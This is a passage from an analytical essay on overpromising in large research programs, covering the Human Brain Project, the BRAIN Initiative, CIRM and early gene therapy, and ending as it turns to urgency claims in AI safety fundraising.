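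| CIRM: at least $6.4 billion for the state | Partly, by 2039 | $641 million in state and local taxes, by a 2019 estimate | The same $5.5 billion |
| Precision Medicine Initiative: closer to cures | No | Risk tests and a screening trial | See next row |
| All of Us: a million participants | Yes | 888,000 | Down nearly 80 percent from 2023 to 2027 |
| Moonshot: ten years' progress in five | No, because it had no unit | 250 projects | Biden relaunched it in 2022 |
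| Moonshot: half the death rate by 2047 | Yes, but not the program's share of the credit | Rate still falling in 2023 | Lost White House support in 2025 |

Funding for the three programs did not follow their results. All of Us came close to a target that could be easily counted, yet its budget collapsed. CIRM received its largest sum after journalists had shown that it had not produced an approved therapy. The main causes were political and legal, so these three cases do not show that funders punish success or reward vagueness. All of Us lost money on a schedule that Congress had set before national enrollment began, and the Moonshot suffered from a change of president. CIRM had a constitutional right to its money and a federal policy to campaign against, and by 2020 it had also built broad support among scientists and patients.

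Neither Proposition 71 nor the Cures Act made later payments depend on medical results. Californians voted on CIRM's record in 2020, but nobody had told them in 2004 what it should achieve by then.

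## The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative

In 2013 the European Union and the United States each announced a large brain research program. The European Human Brain Project won its funding largely by proposing to simulate a human brain in a computer. Within two years it had set that goal aside and removed the scientist who proposed it from its leadership. The American BRAIN Initiative promised tools and maps before cures. It delivered much of this and received several times as much money as the European project, but Congress cut its budget by more than half between 2023 and 2025.

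### Markram's ten-year promise

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005 to simulate a small block of a rat's brain containing about 100,000 neurons. At first he was cautious about simulating a human brain. In 2006 he said the project was "probably going to outlive all of us," according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*.

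Three years later, he told a TED conference in Oxford, "We can do it within 10 years," and offered to send a hologram to talk to them if it worked (Orbiter, 2019). In other talks and articles, he suggested that a simulated brain would speed drug discovery, replace some animal experiments and help explain Alzheimer's, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*.

Markram overpromised, because nothing Blue Brain had published by 2009 justified shortening the estimate from more than a lifetime to ten years. The detailed reconstruction of rat brain tissue that he and his colleagues published in October 2015 contained about 31,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

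The formal bid was more careful. In October 2010 the Human Brain Project team wrote that their main goal was to "pave the way" to simulating the complete human brain by building the shared software, databases and supercomputers this would require. They hoped to model Alzheimer's, schizophrenia and depression and to simulate the effects of drugs, but gave no dates for any treatment. The public, however, mostly heard that Europe was going to build a brain.

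### A contest for a billion euros

In 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, launched a contest for "flagship" technology projects that might help European industry catch up with the United States. It received 26 proposals and shortlisted six, according to *Two science projects win up to $1.3 billion each* (Melvin, 2013). A jury of 25 experts then chose Markram's project and one on graphene, an extremely thin and strong form of carbon. The Commission never named the jurors, most of whom were not neuroscientists.

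Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, told Scientific American that the funding contest had encouraged exaggeration. Someone at a meeting would ask for a more exciting draft, he said, and "then you start promising more, and everyone starts repeating it, even the scientists." His account of the pressure that funding contests create is unusually direct, although he was trying to rescue the project and had some reason to blame the contest. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* quotes Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, who doubted that it would have won without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal."

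The European Commission also exaggerated how much it would pay. In its announcement, *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013), it said the winners would receive "one billion euros each." But it planned to pay only half and expected participants to find the rest, as Abbott had reported a few days earlier in *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (2013). Each project would get €54 million for the first 30 months.

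### What simulating a brain would take

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses, and it sends its own signal when its voltage passes a threshold. To simulate a brain in the detail Markram wanted, programmers would have to know which neurons connect to which, how strong each connection is, how each type of cell responds, and how the connections change as the brain learns. The computer would then repeatedly calculate the state of every cell, advancing the simulation by a fraction of a millisecond each time.

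The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Storing one four-byte number for each would take about 400 terabytes, and updating each number every tenth of a millisecond would take about a billion billion updates per second of simulated time. Markram's team planned to build an exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion operations a second, and expected to need at least a thousand times the computing power of the largest machines of 2010. The first publicly confirmed exascale computer began running in the United States in 2022. The team also wanted to simulate molecules inside the cells, which would require far more computing, but engineers at least knew how to measure their progress.

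The source of the data was much less clear. The neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent pointed out in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that nobody had a detailed map of the connections within and between areas of the brain. Laboratories also had no common format for combining measurements made under different conditions. Programmers would have to guess the missing values, and many different guesses might produce similar activity, so a simulation could look lifelike without working the way a brain does. Frégnac and Laurent thought the most serious gap was the project's lack of biological hypotheses for its simulations to test.

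Other critics thought that even a perfect copy of the brain would explain little about memory or emotion, just as copying a computer atom by atom would explain little about its software.

To make up for the shortage of data, Markram's team planned to study rats, mice, cats and monkeys, find the rules by which neurons grow and connect, and use those rules to fill the gaps in what scans could reveal about people. This might work in principle, but they had to discover the rules first, and nobody could say how long that would take.

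Markram's supporters often compared their critics to the biologists who had opposed the Human Genome Project and turned out to be wrong. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and faced mostly technical problems. NeuroBanter's blog post *The Human Brain Project risks becoming a missed opportunity* (2014) adds that geneticists had agreed in advance on what would count as success.

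### The revolt of 2014

The Human Brain Project began work in October 2013, and its leaders started planning the second phase within months. At the end of May 2014, Markram and the other two members of the executive board decided to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as emotion and decision-making. Eighteen laboratories would lose their place. Stanislas Dehaene, who led that research, withdrew from the second phase on May 30, according to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*.

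On July 7, a group of 154 scientists sent the Commission a protest letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project was "not on course" and had taken an "overly narrow approach" from the beginning. They asked for an open review by named reviewers. If the Commission refused, they wanted the money spent on ordinary neuroscience grants and pledged not to apply for the partner funding that was supposed to supply half of the project's budget. More than 800 scientists eventually signed. The first signatories included May-Britt and Edvard Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October.

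Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who helped organize the letter, said the project had no realistic plan for understanding brain function, "contrary to how it was sold," according to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*.

Some of the letter's signatories had never belonged to the project, so it was not a vote of the project's members. Markram said the critics were a minority and called the charge of secrecy "entirely groundless." Karlheinz Meier, the physicist who headed the computing section, saw nothing unusual in how the project was run. Many neuroscientists also had a financial interest in the dispute because they feared the project would take money from their own research.

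Frégnac and Laurent admitted that neuroscientists, including themselves, had joined the project despite disagreeing with "certain promises used to sell it." They had expected to work out the details later. If more neuroscientists had objected publicly in 2012, the jury might have heard their doubts before it chose the winners.

### The mediation report

That fall the project's board agreed to mediation. A committee of 27 scientists published its report in March 2015, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point.

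The mediators found that Markram chaired every decision-making body in the project and sat on all its advisory boards, so he was in effect advising himself. He and several other board members had approved funding for their own work. The mediators judged a whole-brain simulation premature and thought that "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases had damaged the project's scientific credibility. They recommended fewer and more achievable goals, the return of cognitive neuroscience, open competitions for part of the money, and a more accurate public account of the project's mission.

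At least one mediator, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the open letter, so the committee was not entirely neutral. But it also included people from inside the project, and a separate panel working for the Commission shared some of the committee's concerns, according to Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*.

Scientific American's *Human Brain Project Needs a Rethink* (2015) reports that most of the project's directors disliked the scientific recommendations, which they felt would turn a "visionary project into an average one." They called brain simulation the project's "unique selling point." Their objection was more about the project's appeal to funders than about whether anyone could simulate a brain.

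The directors nevertheless accepted the report. In February, shortly before it came out, they had voted to replace the three-person executive board with a larger one, and Markram lost his place in the leadership. They also reinstated cognitive neuroscience and required every group, including Markram's, to reapply for money every two years.

### From a simulated brain to EBRAINS

By 2016 the project's leaders described their main objective as building a European "infrastructure for brain science" (Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, *The Human Brain Project*, 2016). That year they opened six largely separate computing platforms for purposes such as simulation, medical data and robotics. Over the next few years, the project combined them into EBRAINS, an online collection of data, brain maps and software that scientists anywhere can use.

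The Human Brain Project had cost €607 million when it ended in September 2023. The EU paid €406 million of this. The total also includes partners' contributions, according to the project's final report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), written by a panel of experts who evaluated the project for the Commission, wrongly describes the whole sum as EU funding.

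With this money, about 500 researchers produced more than 3,000 publications and filed 92 patents, but they did not simulate a human brain. One of their most detailed reconstructions covers part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, and contains about five million neurons, roughly one for every 17,000 in a whole brain.

Their best-known product is an atlas with maps of more than 200 brain areas, which they used to identify six previously unknown regions. They also developed computer models of individual patients' brains. In a French trial with 356 participants, doctors are testing whether such a model can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for the results in July 2024. If the trial succeeds, the models will benefit patients, though far fewer than Markram had in mind.

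Pipa and colleagues judged the project a success and called its effect on several fields "transformative." They noted that it had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. These numbers show that scientists find the tools useful, but they don't measure how much scientists have learned about the brain. The panel acknowledged that the brain is "still not fully understood" and that linking its smallest parts to behavior remains at an early stage. It blamed the project's continuing bad reputation on early "perturbations, miscommunications, or misunderstandings." The panel was too kind here, because the mediators had faulted the scientific plan itself.

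Critics were less impressed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Frégnac, who was by then a member of the project. Fred Wolf, a physicist at the University of Göttingen who had left after signing the open letter, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. O'Leary thought the project's lasting legacy was the communities of scientists it had brought together.

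In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it reopened the competition in June and granted the money in January 2024, to fund it until 2026.

### The American plan: tools and maps first

President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013 as "the next great American project," with first-year funding of about $100 million. Many American neuroscientists feared that it was vague and would take money from their grants, much as their European colleagues did. NIH responded by asking a panel of 15 neuroscientists to define the program, and the panel held public workshops for a year before settling on a plan.

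*BRAIN 2025*, which the panel published in June 2014, proposed to develop better ways to record and control the activity of neurons, take a census of the brain's cell types, and map its circuits. These goals were mostly technical, and other scientists could check whether a census or a map existed. The panel hoped that treatments would follow but did not promise any by a certain date. It asked for spending to rise to $400 million a year over the first six years and then to $500 million a year for six more. The total came to $4.5 billion, which Francis Collins, then NIH director, called "a realistic estimate" for a "moon shot initiative," according to The Scientist's *BRAIN Initiative Asks for $4.5B*.

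By 2019 NIH had spent about $1.3 billion on more than 700 awards, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Goals of ACD BRAIN Initiative Working Group 2.0 and Neuroethics Subgroup*. John Ngai, the program's director, later wrote of recording thousands or even millions of neurons at once, and of cell atlases and connection maps for entire brains (Ngai, 2024). Ngai is not a neutral judge, but anyone can inspect the maps. In 2023 researchers supported by the program published a first draft of a human atlas with more than 3,000 types of brain cell. In 2024 others completed a map of every connection in the brain of an adult fruit fly.

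A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. The fly map appeared 15 years after Markram's talk in Oxford, so the critics were right that he lacked the data for a human simulation.

The American program has since put more emphasis on treatment. A companion plan is subtitled "From Cells to Circuits, Toward Cures," according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Priority Areas*. In August 2025, staff presented a research roadmap that included therapies for faulty brain circuits and a shared library of data, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) and Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2025). This emphasis is consistent with the program's original aims, since it had always presented tools as a step toward treatment. But NIH has yet to show that the new tools will lead to widely used therapies, and progress toward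 cures will be harder to check than it was to count cell types.

### Was the European turn drift or repair?

The Human Brain Project had promised to explain how the brain works, but in May 2014 its leaders cut the research on thinking and emotion while keeping the computing. This decision is the strongest evidence that the project drifted from its promise, though its leaders could defend it because a simulation was supposed to produce understanding eventually. The changes in 2015 mostly repaired the project by restoring the missing research and dropping a goal that the available data could not support.

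Those changes repaired the research, but they also took the project further from the public promise that had made it famous, a simulated brain. A project described as a collection of maps and software might not have won the contest. The project's defenders can point to the original grant proposal, which aimed "to build an integrated ICT infrastructure" and only "ultimately" to reproduce the brain's abilities. By that standard, the project ended fairly close to its plan.

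Under the three-condition test, the case for licensing drift is weak. Markram's promise was specific and had a deadline, so its failure was easy to see, and neuroscientists revolted less than a year after work began. The vaguer aim of understanding the brain made it easier for the leaders to defend the 2014 cuts. A modest promise might have avoided the dispute, but if O'Leary is right, it might also have lost the contest.

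### How the two programs fared with funders

The EU paid about €400 million of the €500 million expected from it. By the final figures, partners supplied about €200 million of their €500 million share. The mediators had warned in 2015 that national agencies were reluctant to take part, according to Research Professional News.

The BRAIN Initiative received much more. It got about $1.8 billion from 2023 to 2026 on top of the $1.3 billion through 2019, not counting 2020 through 2022. But its funding was not secure. The table shows its recent budgets in millions of dollars, split into regular NIH money and extra money from the 21st Century Cures Act.

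| Fiscal year | Regular NIH money | Cures Act money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

As with All of Us, the cuts followed the schedule in the Cures Act and did not reflect a judgment of the program's results. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains the 2025 drop this way. Congress still had a choice that year. It funded most of NIH at the 2024 level but specifically lowered the Cures Act money to the scheduled amount, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

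Congress had also cut the program's regular funding from $468 million in 2022 to $230 million in 2023, when the Cures Act money peaked. It did not make up the difference when the Cures Act money fell. The 2026 increase came almost entirely from scheduled Cures Act money, which then ended. Supporters asked Congress for $468 million for fiscal 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. Without new money, the program would have about a third of its 2023 budget.

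The BRAIN Initiative, the more modest program, did better overall, but two cases are too few to show that modesty was the reason. The programs had different funders, and NIH is far richer than the Commission's technology office. The American planners also consulted their critics before they began and awarded grants through ordinary peer review, while the Human Brain Project depended on one man's vision. The American program was not modest in every respect, since Obama and Collins sold it in much the same language that was used for other moonshots.

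The graphene project won the same contest as the Human Brain Project, with the same headline figure of a billion euros and a claim that its materials would revolutionize many industries, but it caused little controversy. Its leaders shared control widely and sought commercial uses for a material that already existed. Good management and a feasible goal may therefore have mattered more than the size of the promise.

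## The costs of overpromising and the arguments in its defence

Critics say that overpromising reduces public trust in science, diverts money from better research, draws patients into risky trials and can turn people against a whole field. There is little direct evidence about trust, but better evidence of harm to patients and research. Much of it comes from gene therapy, which had decades of trouble before it produced approved treatments. Defenders reply that bold promises bring people together and get worthwhile projects started. This is sometimes true, but less often than the best-known success stories suggest.

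### Does overpromising lower trust in science?

Broken promises probably didn't cause the recent fall in Americans' trust in science. Chan (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in Science*, reports that 8 percent of American adults had great trust in science in June 2025, down from 32 percent two years earlier, and dates the decline to early 2025. Promises about genes and stem cells had been failing slowly for decades, which doesn't fit such a sudden drop. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, which uses data up to February 2023, found that Americans had more confidence in science than in nearly any other institution. That confidence had declined, but no faster than confidence in many others.

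In a survey of 68 countries, Cologna and colleagues (2025) found that people who trusted scientists more were less likely to feel let down by scientists' efforts to improve health, solve energy problems and reduce poverty. Disappointment may have lowered trust, but people who already trusted scientists may also have judged them more generously, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

*No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports the most relevant experiment, which was done in Germany. Researchers collected real statements that scientists had made about COVID-19. Some people read statements that had turned out mostly right, and others read statements by the same scientists that had turned out mostly wrong. In a preliminary test with 114 people, the first group's trust in science was 0.74 standard deviations higher, which is a fairly large effect. A random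 person from the first group would trust science more than a random person from the second about 70 percent of the time.

The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.36 to 1.12, and some of the gap may have come from correct statements raising trust. A mistaken remark about a virus also differs from a promise of a cure made to win money. The full study found no evidence that trust affected people's intentions to protect their health.

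Other experiments are less relevant. The randomized trial *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* tested the effect of telling people what they ought to do, rather than the effect of exaggeration. Adding such language to a post about research had no effect on trust in science, which averaged 3.72 in both groups. *The hype effect* randomly assigned 622 Americans to watch one of ten video segments about AI, some more exaggerated than others, but an experiment of this kind measures first impressions, before anyone can know whether the technology will arrive.

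Admitting a failure may damage public trust less than leaders fear. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that the public trusts researchers more when they criticize their own work and say they intend to do better. Earlier studies of how people react to scientific reforms had mixed results. In one, people who learned about proposed reforms trusted psychology less.

The evidence that missed promises lower trust is thin. A good test would follow the same people from a large promise to its failure, which could take 20 years.

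### Gene therapy's early promises

Gene therapy treats disease by changing the genes in a patient's cells. Doctors usually deliver the new gene with a vector, most often a virus altered to carry the gene without causing its usual disease. In September 1990 doctors at NIH gave the first approved treatment to Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old with a severe immune deficiency. She did well, but she was also taking a drug that replaced the enzyme she lacked, so nobody could tell how much the gene therapy had helped.

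Gene therapy grew quickly anyway. By June 1995, researchers had transferred genes into 597 people. NIH was spending about $200 million a year on related research, and companies were spending more. Brown (2003) writes in *Hope Against Hype* that people once thought gene therapy would entirely replace conventional drugs. At a congressional hearing in the mid-1990s, members heard from DeSilva and her father, one of her doctors, an investment banker and the president of a gene therapy company.

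Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, worried about what he called "hyperbolic claims" for gene therapy and asked a panel to examine the field. Orkin and Motulsky (1995), in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, wrote that no gene therapy had yet been definitively shown to help patients. The so-called clinical trials were small experiments, most of them too poorly designed to teach researchers much. The panel blamed scientists and their sponsors for "overselling" results, which had led the public to think the field was more advanced than it was.

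The panel also thought that enthusiasm had distorted the research. Scientists had hurried into human experiments without learning enough about the diseases or building better vectors. NIH's own laboratories spent about 5 percent of their budget on gene therapy, compared with about 1 percent of the money NIH gave to outside researchers. Many of the NIH laboratories were trying similar, inadequate vectors on different organs. Orkin and Motulsky pointed out that statins, the widely used cholesterol drugs, came from research on how the body regulates cholesterol. They wrote that in the climate of 1995, scientists who found a disease gene might have thought mainly about replacing it and missed the drugs.

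This is better evidence of misdirected research than biologists had in their dispute over genome money, because the panel could name the work that gene therapists had neglected. But the panel called the amount NIH was spending appropriate, and wanted gene therapy to compete with other research for future grants.

The panel feared that patients would suffer too. People with cystic fibrosis might neglect their lung care because they believed a cure was "just around the corner," and couples might decide whether to have children based on the same belief. The panel presented these as risks and did not report how often they happened.

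Brown gives more direct testimony from discussion groups with people who had Parkinson's disease. They followed news of each breakthrough closely and had learned to doubt it. One participant said, "You hear about it and then it's gone." Another thought scientists should wait to tell the general public until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use.

Some gene therapists defended the early trials. Ronald Crystal, who was working on cystic fibrosis, said in Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?* that "Humans are not big mice." He argued that researchers had to move back and forth between the laboratory and patients. The panel partly agreed, because the cystic fibrosis experiments had shown that patients reacted more strongly than expected to adenoviruses, a common type of vector.

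The companies had a different defense. In Kathryn Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, Alan Smith of Genzyme agreed that hyping the field did not help, but said that "part of running a business is getting funded." The need for funding helps explain why companies exaggerated, but it is a weaker justification for doing so.

The panel's criticism did not reduce the field's funding. In mid-1999, Varmus told the American Society of Gene Therapy that researchers had taken the advice seriously and that public expectations had become more realistic. Funding for gene therapy had risen 80 percent since 1995, according to Strickland, who covered the speech for BioWorld Today. NIH's whole budget grew by nearly 40 percent over the same period, less than half as much.

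### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

That September, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, but he controlled it with diet and drugs. The trial tested the safety of a treatment for babies with a deadly form of the disorder, and he volunteered to help them. Four days after doctors infused an adenovirus into his liver, he died of a massive immune reaction.

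Federal investigators found that the researchers had treated him even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company that could profit from the research. In a later legal settlement, the researchers admitted no wrongdoing.

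It is hard to say how much overpromising contributed to Gelsinger's death. He did not expect the treatment to cure him, although his father later said a doctor had told the family about encouraging results in another patient. The immediate problems were a dangerous vector, poor reporting and an incomplete warning. But the panel had warned in 1995 about overselling, financial conflicts and reactions to adenoviruses. If the field had been more cautious, researchers might have waited longer before giving a fairly healthy volunteer such a high dose.

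The government halted the university's gene therapy trials and tightened its oversight of others. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 Boston Globe article that said the death had "effectively frozen" the entire field. A second setback came from a French trial for children born with almost no immune system. The treatment worked for most of them, but by early 2003 two had developed leukemia, and regulators suspended similar trials.

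But "frozen" is too strong. Later in 2003, the British government promised £10 million to revive gene therapy research and suggested that regulators might license treatments within five to ten years. Brown saw this as more official optimism, yet European regulators approved their first gene therapy, Glybera, within that period, in 2012. It failed commercially, with only one paying patient before its maker withdrew it.

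### What reached patients

American regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2017, 27 years after DeSilva's treatment. The table gives some examples, with rough patient numbers that include people treated in trials.

| Therapy | Condition | U.S. approval | Price at launch | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kymriah | Leukemia | 2017 | $475,000 | Thousands |
| Luxturna | An inherited form of blindness | 2017 | $850,000 | Hundreds |
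| Zolgensma | Spinal muscular atrophy | 2019 | $2.1 million | Several thousand |
| Skysona | A rare brain disease in boys | 2022 | $3 million | About a hundred |
| Kresladi | LAD-1, an immune disorder | 2026 | Probably millions | Nine in its main trial |

Hilberg and colleagues cite counts of approved products for 2023 that range from 22 to more than 100, depending partly on whether the count includes related cell and RNA treatments. Most of the people who have benefited had blood cancers and received CAR T-cell therapies such as Kymriah, which together have been given to tens of thousands of patients.

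Babies with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy usually died before the age of two, but many of those treated early with Zolgensma can now sit or walk. However, nobody knows how long the effects of most of these therapies will last, and at least seven of the 67 boys in Skysona's trials have developed blood cancers.

Even successful treatments have often failed commercially. Bluebird Bio, which developed Skysona, left Europe after governments refused to pay its prices, and its shares lost more than 94 percent of their value between 2018 and September 2022. Pfizer withdrew its hemophilia gene therapy, Beqvez, less than a year after American regulators approved it.

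The setbacks have not made newspapers much more skeptical. Hilberg and colleagues read 176 articles about gene therapy that six British and American newspapers published between 2020 and April 2023. The coverage was overwhelmingly positive, and articles that praised a treatment's effectiveness rarely discussed whether patients could get it. This is some evidence against a lasting backlash, though newspapers may be more enthusiastic than their readers.

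### Did the promises delay gene therapy or keep it alive?

Gene therapy research was expensive for decades before it produced anything to sell. *Time* reported that large drug companies were buying gene therapy firms with few clinical results in the mid-1990s. It is hard to believe they would have done so without the hope of treating major diseases, so the early promises probably helped the field grow.

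By 1995, though, the field did not need to exaggerate. Its leaders became more cautious over the next four years, at least by Varmus's account, and its funding kept increasing. An established field with companies and laboratories behind it could lower expectations without losing money, which a new field might have found harder.

The most important obstacle was the vectors, which no promise could fix. After Gelsinger's death, Wilson lost his post as the institute's director and turned to adeno-associated viruses, which are much smaller than adenoviruses and usually provoke a weaker immune reaction. His laboratory discovered the adeno-associated virus that carries the gene in Zolgensma. This was the kind of basic research on vectors that Orkin and Motulsky had wanted NIH to support.

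The early promises about gene therapy probably brought in money sooner and pushed researchers into human trials before they had good enough vectors. Nobody can say whether the first approvals would have come earlier with less hype. The new vectors took years to develop, so a more modest start might have saved lives and money without changing the date of those approvals much.

### Backlash against a whole field

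Xenotransplantation, or transplanting animal organs into people, collapsed more abruptly. In the 1990s its supporters promised an unlimited supply of organs from genetically altered pigs. British regulators allowed experiments on monkeys and baboons that were among the most severe the law permitted, partly because human trials seemed close. One member of the supervising body later admitted to Brown that they and many colleagues had not expected "a long haul." The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the leading British firm, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

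Drawing on Van Lente, Brown explains why such collapses can be sudden. As doubts grow, promoters have to speak more confidently to keep their supporters, until they can no longer keep this up. Xenotransplantation did later recover. Surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in 2022, and formal trials of pig kidneys began in 2025. The long gap may be due as much to biology as to damaged reputations, because researchers needed better ways to edit pig genes.

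Members of the public can lose money too. The company deCODE Genetics planned to use Icelanders' health records and DNA to find disease genes, and many Icelanders bought its shares on an unregulated market. By late 2002, the shares had lost more than 90% of their original value. American companies had a legal incentive to warn investors. A January 2000 press release about Venter's company, Celera, listed the risks, including "no precedent" for its business plan, but the speeches at the White House that June included no similar warning.

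### Promises that help make themselves true

The best defense of bold promises is that some goals are achievable only if enough people believe in them. Suppose a new technology needs 60 laboratories to work on it. Joining costs each laboratory $4 million, and each receives $10 million if at least 60 join but nothing otherwise. A laboratory should join if it thinks the chance of reaching 60 is above 40 percent. If everyone puts the chance at 30 percent, nobody joins and the technology fails, but if a respected scientist persuades them that it is 50 percent, they all join and it succeeds.

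If anything, the scientist's forecast was too low, because making it brought about the result. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* distinguishes this kind of promise from the everyday kind, which obliges the person who makes it to keep it. Sociologists of technology also use the word for an attractive picture of the future that leads many people to invest and work in ways that may bring it about.

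The computer industry is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to plan around his prediction, and each had to keep up because it expected the others to. The goal of a $1,000 genome may have worked similarly, by giving sequencing companies and funders a common target.

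This defence applies when the main obstacle is that people are waiting for one another, but not when it is a fact of nature. If 60 laboratories had joined Markram's effort to simulate the brain, they would still have lacked a map of the brain's connections. A promise can also coordinate people without being an overpromise. The scientist in the example could honestly say, "This will probably work if 60 of us join," and ask each laboratory to commit on condition that enough others do.

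Brown doubts that people can do entirely without hype, because a new field has no record to point to and must compete with others for attention. Scientists do face that pressure, but the technical goals of the Human Genome Project brought many laboratories together, and those goals included no promise of a cure.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman had a different defence. After visiting 11 development projects financed by the World Bank, he argued in 1967 that planners often underestimate both the difficulty of a project and their own ability to solve problems. The first mistake leads them to start projects they would otherwise be too timid to attempt, and they then find ways to solve the problems that arise. He called this the Hiding Hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand.

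His best-known example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Its planners expected to make pulp from nearby bamboo forests, but soon after the mill opened, 85 percent of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere, imported pulp, used lumber and looked for faster-growing species. The mill survived and employed thousands of people. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built it if they had known what would happen.

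In 2016 Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that Hirschman had mistaken the exception for the rule. More often, they said, planners are too optimistic about both the difficulties and their ability to overcome them. They called this the Malevolent Hiding Hand. Their evidence came from 2,062 infrastructure projects built between 1927 and 2013, according to Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins's *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*. If Hirschman was right about the typical project, benefits should have exceeded their forecasts by more than costs did. Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* reports that the average project instead cost substantially more than planned and delivered substantially less benefit, a result very unlikely to be due to chance.

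Several researchers objected. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, argued that Flyvbjerg had misread a qualitative insight by testing it statistically. *The Hiding Hand* (2018) conceded that Hirschman had argued his case poorly but valued much of his approach. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, complained that Flyvbjerg had ignored benefits over a project's full life. In Ika's sample of 161 World Bank projects, the benevolent kind was more common, at 13 percent against about 3 percent, though most projects fell into neither group.

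Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, accepted that the Hiding Hand exists and estimated that it occurs in one project in five. He disputed only Hirschman's claim that it is typical.

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins then examined 43 dams, 23 of which went well over budget. Of those 23, 14 still produced more value than they cost, with gains totalling about $11.3 billion, while the other nine lost about $2.3 billion. This is the best evidence for Hirschman's argument, though it covers only one kind of project. The calculation left out benefits such as irrigation and flood control.

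The results differ partly because the researchers defined success differently. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $200 million, and it actually costs $150 million and brings $180 million. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins would count it as a success for the Hiding Hand because it was worth building. By Flyvbjerg's standard it counts against Hirschman, because the cost was higher than planned and the benefit lower. Planners who knew the true figures would still have approved this dam, so ignorance did no good. Hirschman's argument requires a project that was worth doing but that better-informed people would have refused, and none of the researchers observed what better-informed people would have decided.

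Hirschman's argument is most plausible when people are too timid, effort can overcome the difficulties, and the project can be stopped with little loss if it can't. Sequencing the human genome comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Scientists called it feasible before it was, and engineers then solved the remaining problems. The argument is weakest when failure is irreversible, as with Gelsinger's death.

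Hirschman's argument also doesn't excuse deception, because his planners fooled themselves. By contrast, Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment" and that nothing would be approved if people knew the real cost. A promoter who knows the real cost and hides it makes the decision for the people who will have to pay.

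### The projects nobody hears about

Success stories are poor evidence for or against overpromising, because people remember the projects that survived. Imagine 100 research programs that all overpromise. Twenty succeed, and the other 80 close and are forgotten. A historian who studies only the 20 will see an extravagant promise behind every success and may conclude that such promises help. The historian would also need to study the 80 failures and a group of programs that promised less. If 20 of every 100 modest programs succeed too, overpromising made no difference to the success rate.

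Flyvbjerg accused Hirschman of choosing his 11 projects in a way that favored his conclusion. Using Zolgensma to justify the 1990 enthusiasm for gene therapy would be the same mistake, because other fields made similar promises and have produced little.

The bias also weakens the critics' case. Flyvbjerg's 2,062 projects had all been built, so his data leave out good projects that planners turned down after an honest estimate. If Hirschman was right, a little more ignorance would have saved those projects. A study of research funding would have the same gap unless it included rejected proposals and estimated what they would have achieved.

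## Urgency claims in AI safety fundraising

People who raise money for AI safety usually warn of a danger, whereas medical researchers usually promise a benefit. AI safety is research and advocacy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The warnings rely on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach particular levels of ability. Recent warnings about the speed of AI progress have been more accurate than most other forecasts. There is much less evidence that any particular grant makes AI safer, and whether donors should give immediately depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

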